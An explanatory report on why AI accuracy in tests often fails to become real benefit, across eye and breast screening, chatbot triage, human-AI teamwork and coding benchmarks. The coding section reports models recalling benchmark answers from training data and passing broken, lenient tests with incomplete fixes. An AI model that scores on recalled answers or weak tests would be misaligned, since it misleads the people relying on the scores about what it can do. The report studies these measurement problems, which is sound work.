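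This problem can remain large after years of use. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or its sister company Verily, studied the same system at 45 sites in India. Clinics there take up to three photos per eye and, if none is usable, give the patient drops to widen the pupil. In a random sample of 4,537 photos from 2019 to 2023, one per patient, the system rejected 947 (20.9%) as unreadable, close to the share in Thailand. It detected moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. More photos in the sample therefore called for a referral because they were unreadable than because the system detected retinopathy of that severity.

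Human graders judged only 596 of the photos unreadable, so the system must have rejected at least 351 that the graders could read. Brant and colleagues explain that the system's quality threshold favors diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose a different threshold. They also found that 32.5% of photos were ungradable among patients over 60, compared with 14.9% among younger patients, possibly because older patients more often have cataracts and similar clouding and their pupils widen less.

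On the photos it graded, the system detected sight-threatening disease with 95.9% sensitivity and 94.9% specificity, for an accuracy of about 95%. When the rejected photos are included, it gave a correct answer for about 75% of patients. The most serious error would have been failing to refer a patient with severe disease to an ophthalmologist, which did not happen in the sample. The system marked four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral.

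Better photography would help. A US program that put AI eye screening into primary care clinics also had trouble with unusable photos. An expert who commented on the program for The Hospitalist said clinics could fix the problem by training their photographers and continuing to monitor the results.

### From a correct result to a patient in treatment

A larger prospective study of the system in Thailand, which Google helped fund, covered nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening program* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), the system graded patients' photos in real time while regional retina specialists checked each image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists decided the correct answers. For vision-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%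 and the regional specialists' was 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was about the same, but the system found 91.4% of the cases and the regional specialists found 84.8%.

Accuracy in clinics largely matched accuracy in the laboratory, at least on the photos that were counted. Some products do less well. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 photos from US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders.

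The Thai study referred 31.5% of its 7,651 patients, for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable photos or poor eyesight. If the health ministry met its target of screening 60% of people with diabetes and 31.5% of those screened needed a referral, eye clinics would receive about 850,000 referrals a year. Even with fast and accurate readings, patients would then wait to see a specialist instead of waiting for one to read their photos. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues measured whether the system read photos correctly and warned that large screening programs also have to take workflows and local conditions into account.

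*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (LSHTM, 2026) reports on a trial in Tanzania in which 2,378 people at 24 hospitals received either AI-supported or standard screening. Among those with retinopathy that needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Faster results are a likely reason, since staff can more easily persuade a patient who is still at the clinic than one they must contact weeks later. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a referral had not seen a specialist after eight weeks.

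Attendance can matter far more than a few points of sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 people have disease that needs a specialist, and screening has the sensitivity measured in Thailand and the attendance rates measured in Tanzania. Screening finds 914 people, and at the standard group's attendance rate, 166 reach a specialist within eight weeks. A perfect detector would raise that to 182, while the original detector with the AI group's attendance rate would raise it to 328. The two studies used different populations and probably different definitions of disease, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a clinic with such low attendance clearly has more to gain from better follow-up than from a better model.

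Google's system has since spread mostly in India. Brant and colleagues report that it has screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. They estimate that at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, have received referrals since 2019. That is probably a substantial benefit, because half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. But the estimate doesn't show how many of these people got treatment, or how many would have got it without the system. In *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, Google says it is licensing the model to companies that aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over 10 years. According to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025), the Thai plan is to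 reach around 1 million people in a decade, or about 2% of Thailand's diabetes patients a year.

### Software that marked suspicious spots

The main problem in the Thai clinics was getting an answer from the system, whereas early breast-screening software gave radiologists far more output than they could use. This software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), reached hospitals in the late 1990s. The radiologist read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and then looked at it again with the software's marks on suspicious spots before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most US mammography clinics adopted CAD after Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to pay extra for it.

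Two large studies found that computer-aided detection (CAD) had not made mammography screening more accurate. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the change, which means 30 more needless recalls for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

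By the time of the second study, clinics had moved from film to digital images and radiologists had years of practice with CAD. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman and colleagues analyzed more than 600,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD missed more cancers when they used it.

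Neither study assigned CAD at random, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss in data of this size.

The number of false marks is a plausible explanation. Suppose that 1,000 women come for screening, five have cancer, and the radiologist would find four of the cancers unaided. The software marks all five cancers, but it also puts an average of two false marks on each woman's images. The radiologist therefore has to consider about 2,000 false marks to get one mark that helps, the one on the fifth cancer.

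If the radiologist correctly dismisses 99% of the false marks, the remaining 1% still cause 20 needless recalls. That might be acceptable for finding one more cancer. But to find it, the radiologist has to dismiss 1,980 marks and still take the right one seriously, although it may look much like the others. After several hundred useless marks, a radiologist has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too, and may start ignoring them, as hospital staff learned to ignore frequent sepsis alerts. The software then provides no benefit, but trusting the marks would lead to too many recalls.

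Missing marks can also do harm. If a radiologist comes to rely on the software to point out problems, a cancer it missed becomes easier to overlook because the unmarked area looks safer than it is. This would fit the lower sensitivity that Lehman and colleagues found with the software among radiologists who worked both with and without it, although their data can't show what the radiologists were thinking.

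### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence for AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara first estimated how likely each examination was to show cancer. One radiologist then read each lower-risk examination, and two read each higher-risk one. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

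*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings. The table's last three rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
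| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| All cancers | about 420 | about 355 |

Radiologists with AI found about 30% more cancers at screening than those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Aggregate accuracy barely differed, at about 98% in both groups, because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer.

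The AI group also needed 44% fewer screen readings in interim results, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Each woman's examination is normally read twice, so a cut of this size implies that about 88% of the examinations went to a single reader.

Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself mean that more women benefited. The women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Many of these may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Bad Medicine Even Worse* objects to AI in breast screening because screening already finds many harmless tumors, and a more sensitive reader may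 find more of them.

Sensitivity can't settle the question because it counts a harmless cancer found at screening as a success. If the AI group had had the same 355 cancers as the other group, with 82 of them appearing between screenings, its sensitivity would have been about 77%. Later screening rounds should help, because if the extra cancers were just found earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the following years.

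Interval cancers are closer to what patients care about, since they are the ones that screening failed to catch in time. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial required only that AI-supported screening not be meaningfully worse, and it met that requirement. The types of cancer are somewhat encouraging. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of invasive interval cancers was 16% lower in the AI group. Epocrates, a medical reference service, also notes fewer large tumors and fewer of the generally more aggressive subtypes. These are small subgroups of about 175 cancers, so the differences are uncertain. The saving in radiologists' time is much better established, and it would be useful even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same.

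### The model or the workflow?

CAD gave radiologists more to look at and MASAI took work away, but that difference alone may not explain why CAD failed and MASAI succeeded. The software had also changed. Deep learning models trained on large collections of mammograms began to outperform older methods in the mid-2010s, according to the newsletter *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. Screening practice also differed between the countries. US radiologists usually read alone and, in Lehman and colleagues' data, recalled more than 8% of women without cancer, while the Swedish teams recalled 1.5%. Unlike the US studies, MASAI was a randomized trial.

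The saving in work, at least, must come from the change in workflow, because software that only adds marks to every image leaves the number of readings the same, however good the marks are.

Taking the second reader away from most examinations can't have raised the detection rate, because it gives radiologists fewer chances to spot a cancer. The software must have supplied information that changed how they read. Its marks may have been better than those of CAD, or its sorting may have helped. Suppose six in 1,000 women have cancer, and the software sends 120 of the 1,000 examinations to two readers, including five of the six that show cancer. About 4% of the women in that group have cancer, compared with 0.6% of all the women. A radiologist who knows an examination comes from that group has good reason to look longer and to take a faint shadow seriously.

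The sorting saves work even if the model is inaccurate, but it is safe only with an accurate one. If weaker software put two of the six cancers in the pile for double reading, the other four would be among the 880 examinations that now get one reader instead of two. The hospital would save the same amount of work but would probably miss more cancers.

MASAI doesn't show how much of the extra detection came from better marks and how much from the sorting, because the women in the trial got both or neither. A trial could separate the two by randomly assigning examinations to standard reading, marks alone, sorting alone, or both. It would also need a group sorted by the old CAD software to measure how much the newer model contributed.

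Running a model in the background can't show whether its accuracy turns into benefit. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* reports that Google tested its breast screening system this way at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care, and adjusted the threshold to suit local recall rates. Such a test can show whether the software connects to the hospital's systems and how it performs on local patients, but not whether radiologists would follow the output, because none of them acts on it. One effect of the workflow is clearer in the Thai eye clinics, where Beede says patients were spared needless trips after the researchers changed what happened when a photo was rejected. The model was no more accurate, so that benefit came from the workflow.

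## Why do people with an accurate chatbot often do worse than the chatbot alone?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to describe it and then judge the reply without medical training. People can make mistakes at either step, even if the model does well on medical questions. In breast screening, by contrast, the software and the radiologist examine the same image.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life and must decide what to do. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Each participant read a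 scenario as if it were happening to them, chose an action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

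When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot, which implies a success rate a little under one half. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

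The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized. This favors a model that lists several conditions over participants, who named 1.33 on average. The models were also much weaker at choosing an action than at naming conditions. Alone, they chose the right action 56.3% of the time, so even people who always copied the model's choice would have gained only about 13 percentage points.

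### Where the right answers went missing

The chat transcripts show how often each model mentioned a relevant condition to its user. The table compares this with how the same models did alone.

| Model | Right action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

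More than a quarter of the relevant answers never reached the user. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine never did.

This is not surprising, because the scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details and a layperson may not know which symptoms matter. Doctors deal with the same problem by interviewing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis. Tests that give a model a finished description of the case leave out that interview.

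The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model wrote mainly about a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

Users then omitted about half of the relevant conditions that the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, so users could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

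The losses multiply. With the three models averaged and the figures rounded,

final success = 95% alone × 72% that survive the conversation × 50% that survive the user's choice ≈ 34%

This is a simplification, since some users may have thought of a relevant condition themselves. But by this estimate, a better score for the model alone would help little. If the models had been perfect on the full scenarios and the other two rates had stayed the same, final success would have risen to only 36%. If users had instead kept 75% of the relevant suggestions they received, it would have risen to about 51%.

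### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with the licensing exam questions in MedQA. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. For some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Across scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

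An exam question states the facts needed to answer it in medical language and offers a short list of options. It therefore measures roughly how accurate the model is when given the facts, and leaves out the user's conversation with the model and the user's final choice. The models were already near the top on accuracy, so most of the differences in users' results had to come from the conversation and the choice.

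Simulated patients did not reproduce people's results, although they should come closer than a test that involves no conversation. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 chats with the same three models, ten for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their behavior also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right action either every time or never.

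The simulation did not even show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing an action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

Simulated users have the same weakness outside medicine. The benchmark τ-bench tests how well an AI agent handles customer service requests for an airline and a shop, with a language model normally playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the customer's role to 451 people and to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers typically gave a full name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a person might just ask for help with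 a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more when something went wrong.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from simulated scores would not correct them. Switching the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

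Using a stronger model to simulate the customer doesn't reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were consistently more realistic only within OpenAI's GPT series. When they also told a simulator how people had behaved, some of its behavior became more like that of people, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Newer models and real symptoms

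The most obvious objection to the UK experiment is that all three models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, since participants used them between August and October 2024. Participants were also acting, so they were not in pain or afraid, and they could not check for symptoms that the text didn't mention. A real patient can answer more follow-up questions but may be too worried to describe the problem calmly, so it is hard to say which way the acting biases the results.

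An earlier trial had a similar result to the UK experiment. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 laypeople in Germany judged how urgently somebody with certain symptoms needed care, before and after seeing advice. Accuracy barely changed for the half who saw ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before, 54.2% after), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% for the half who saw advice from Ada, a dedicated symptom-checking app. The researchers had entered the full case themselves and showed participants only the result, so users leaving out symptoms can't explain why ChatGPT didn't help. The cause must be the advice or how people used it. Ada's results show that laypeople can benefit from advice on a screen. The results date from March 2024, so they may not hold for newer models.

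The closest tests with later models also changed other parts of the design. The largest, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own health problems to an assistant built on Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions. One left the user to steer the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four had instructions to gather more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if one of its top five entries matched a diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health care provider.

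All four versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the user-led one, by 28% on average. The two that asked the standard questions medical students learn were correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement over the user-led version is good evidence that a chatbot can get much of the information people leave out by asking for it.

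Ordinary assistants have rarely asked clarifying questions about people's health, although asking more often requires no new medical knowledge. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a baseline assistant asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies to people's health questions, compared with 87.7% for a version designed to seek context.

SymptomAI scored the assistant's list, though, not what users concluded from it. In the UK experiment, users left half of the relevant suggestions out of their conclusions, and a better interview may not prevent this. Only 1,228 SymptomAI participants had reported a diagnosis to compare with, and people who see a doctor may differ from those who don't.

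Newer products can still give bad advice about urgency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to written cases, with no real users. The system underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised patients with impending respiratory failure to be evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When the description of a borderline case added that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice often changed, mostly toward less urgent care. Real users may well mention such things.

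### Medical students who beat the model

Some trials find large benefits from using a chatbot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 68 medical students in Germany diagnosed three written cases. Students with GPT-4o and conventional resources got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students with conventional resources alone. The GPT-4o group also did slightly better than the model's own first suggestions, which were right 71.6% of the time.

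GPT-4o was one of the models in the UK experiment, so a better model can't explain the difference. The students knew some medicine, and they had to enter a standard prompt and the complete case, repeating the entry if anything was missing. Many laypeople had not given the model a full description. The prompt asked for five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation, which probably made the choice easier too.

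The averages also hide a large difference between the cases. In one, a 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, but GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. The table separates this case from the other two. The article appears to repeat the overall percentages by mistake for one of those, a case of lupus, so the first row is calculated from the totals.

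| | Students without GPT-4o | Students with GPT-4o | GPT-4o's first suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasculitis and lupus cases | 21% | 90% | 99% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis case | 56% | 53% | 18% |
| All three cases | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

On the two cases where the model was nearly always right, students with the model did somewhat worse than the model alone. They did better overall because of the case it usually got wrong, but consulting the model made students less accurate even on that case. Of these 34 students, 73.5% had correctly chosen rheumatoid arthritis before consulting it, and only 52.9% did afterward. The share who chose juvenile arthritis rose from 2.9% to 38.2%.

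The trial shows that people with some training can benefit greatly from a model, at least when they give it the whole case. It is much less certain whether they would usually beat the model, because with only three cases, the result depends almost entirely on how many the model happens to get wrong.

### Doctors who left out good advice

Practicing doctors should be even better at judging a model's suggestions. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues, who created the NOHARM benchmark of harmful medical errors, tested 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases, they could use internet searches and medical references but no AI; for two, they could chat with GPT-5.4; and for two, they could use any tool, including commercial medical AI. The order varied between physicians, and graders scored the plans the same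 way as the models' answers.

Physicians scored modestly higher with access to AI in both kinds of case, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Part of the reason is that some barely used it. Those who messaged GPT-5.4 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The gain looked larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI, but physicians chose whether to use it, so the larger figure may partly reflect differences between the physicians and cases involved.

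In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If the physicians had added everything the model recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats. The physicians therefore contributed useful actions that the model had missed. They lost points mainly by leaving things out, just as the UK participants had left out relevant conditions.

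The comparison with the models may be somewhat unfair to doctors. The score rewards completeness, and the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Doctors may leave out routine counseling or follow-up that any colleague would take for granted. However, the instructions asked for comprehensive plans and were nearly the same for doctors and models.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found the same pattern in biology. Novices with access to several leading models did better than novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

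### When a pair beats its better half

These results are fairly typical of research on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

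The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so a typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But they again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effects allowed this comparison. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact figures may contain errors, but the overall pattern is more credible because it agrees with the earlier study.

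Given this background, it is unsurprising that people using chatbots in the UK experiment did worse than the chatbots alone. But it is unusual that they did no better than people without a chatbot, and were worse at naming conditions, so the result should not be taken as typical of how people do with a language model.

The 2024 analysis also found that pairs tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46), and to fall short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). A simple calculation helps to explain why. Suppose a person and a model each answer a yes-or-no question, and the person makes the final choice. When the two agree, there is nothing to decide. When they disagree, one of them is right. If q is the probability that the person then sides with the right answer,

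joint accuracy = P(both right) + q × P(they disagree)

To beat the model alone, the pair must end up with the right answer more often than the model does in cases where the person and the model disagree. The better the model is compared with the person, the more often it is right in those cases, and the harder it is to improve on accepting its answer every time.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Assuming both tasks had two possible answers and people's errors were independent of the AI's, people sided with the right answer in about 60% of disagreements over reviews, but needed 69% to match the AI. With the birds, they chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements and needed only 61%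 to match their own unaided accuracy. People who know birds can tell when the AI has made a mistake, but people who can't recognize a fake review have little basis for overruling it. A layperson choosing between two unfamiliar diagnoses also has little basis for overruling a chatbot.

The formula assumes that people can only accept or reject a fixed answer. In a conversation they can also question it, which may lead to answers that neither they nor the model had at the start. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly. The estimated gain was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, and 16 points with a small Llama model, which scored 39% alone.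 People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they can't just have been copying.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people got a recommendation and an explanation from an AI but could not reply. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that conversing with the AI helps, although the two experiments also used different tasks and different AI. In the rheumatology trial, for example, two students who had correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the juvenile disease it had suggested, and then kept their original diagnosis.

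People in the UK experiment could also ask the chatbot questions, but they still did poorly. Multiple-choice questions are probably easier to work on with a chatbot because they already contain the relevant facts, so users don't have to decide which ones to mention, and a person who can follow a step in a physics problem can check it. Some people were also better than others at working with the model, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that users got better answers when their messages showed more attention to what information the model had and lacked.

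## Does passing a coding benchmark mean that the code is usable?

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs by itself. It leaves less of the work to its user than a medical chatbot does, and a computer can check much of its output. Agents now complete large software projects. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that public models can finish some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Agents are plainly useful, but it is hard to measure how useful. A team can't tell from a benchmark score how much of an agent's code it can keep or how much time the agent will save.

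### How SWE-bench Verified scores an agent

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub that the project has since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and proposes a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second already passes and should still pass afterward, which checks that the change has not broken something else. The agent gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of the 500 problems it solves.

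By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. The tests check only what the code does in the situations their writers thought of. A project also needs code that follows its conventions and that its developers can read and safely change later, so an agent with this score may not be able to take over four-fifths of a project's issues.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often agents' changes meet that wider standard. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, or merges. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4,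 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, so even a flawless agent could not expect to have every change accepted. METR allowed for this by dividing acceptance rates by the human one:

scaled acceptance = share of changes accepted / 0.68

METR's published averages imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the benchmark's tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, which scales to 34%. The scaled merge rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR concluded that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

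Maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, others because they broke code elsewhere, and others because they did not properly resolve the issue even though they had passed the tests. A developer can often tidy up a clumsy change in a few minutes, but a change that doesn't work may take up more time than it saves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

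METR checked whether the maintainers were just fussy about details by counting a change as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their benchmark scores.

The study was harder on the agents than ordinary work would be, because each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, while a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thought that better prompting and a chance to revise could fix many of the problems, and it did not claim that the models were unable to write mergeable code. The study was also lenient in one way, because maintainers had to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

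The study also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Maintainer acceptance seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference shrank to 4 points, with a large margin of error, when METR kept only models that were state of the art at release. The results therefore don't show whether the gap is larger or smaller for the agents people use now.

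### Faulty tests

The maintainers found changes that passed when they should have failed. OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified by screening an older benchmark for bad problems, found many correct changes that failed. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

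In about a third of the 138 problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One issue was a request for a code-diagramming program to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In about another fifth of the problems, the tests checked for things the issue had not requested. One issue described a single missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three separate issues, and models often fixed the one described and failed on the other two.

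The faults affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that relied only on the issue and the code would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. It could do better if its training data included the answers, which is likely because the projects are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the issue did not clearly specify. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce either the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for at least some problems. At the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall of the answers.

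METR's maintainers found far fewer correct changes that failed the tests. They reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a change for only one of those issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests would be more common among those. A sample of 27 issues is also too small to rule out a rate several times higher than one in 27.

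OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

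If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80%, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an agent can pass with an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, the engineers who reviewed them chose this as the main fault more often than any other. Tests that are too strict lower the score and tests that are too lenient raise it, so a plausible overall score could hide many wrong marks in both directions.

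### Newer tests of mergeability

FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition released in June 2026, tries to score code on what a maintainer would look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Besides running tests, the benchmark checks whether the agent changed only what it needed to and whether the code follows the project's style, partly by having a language model review it. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix worked.

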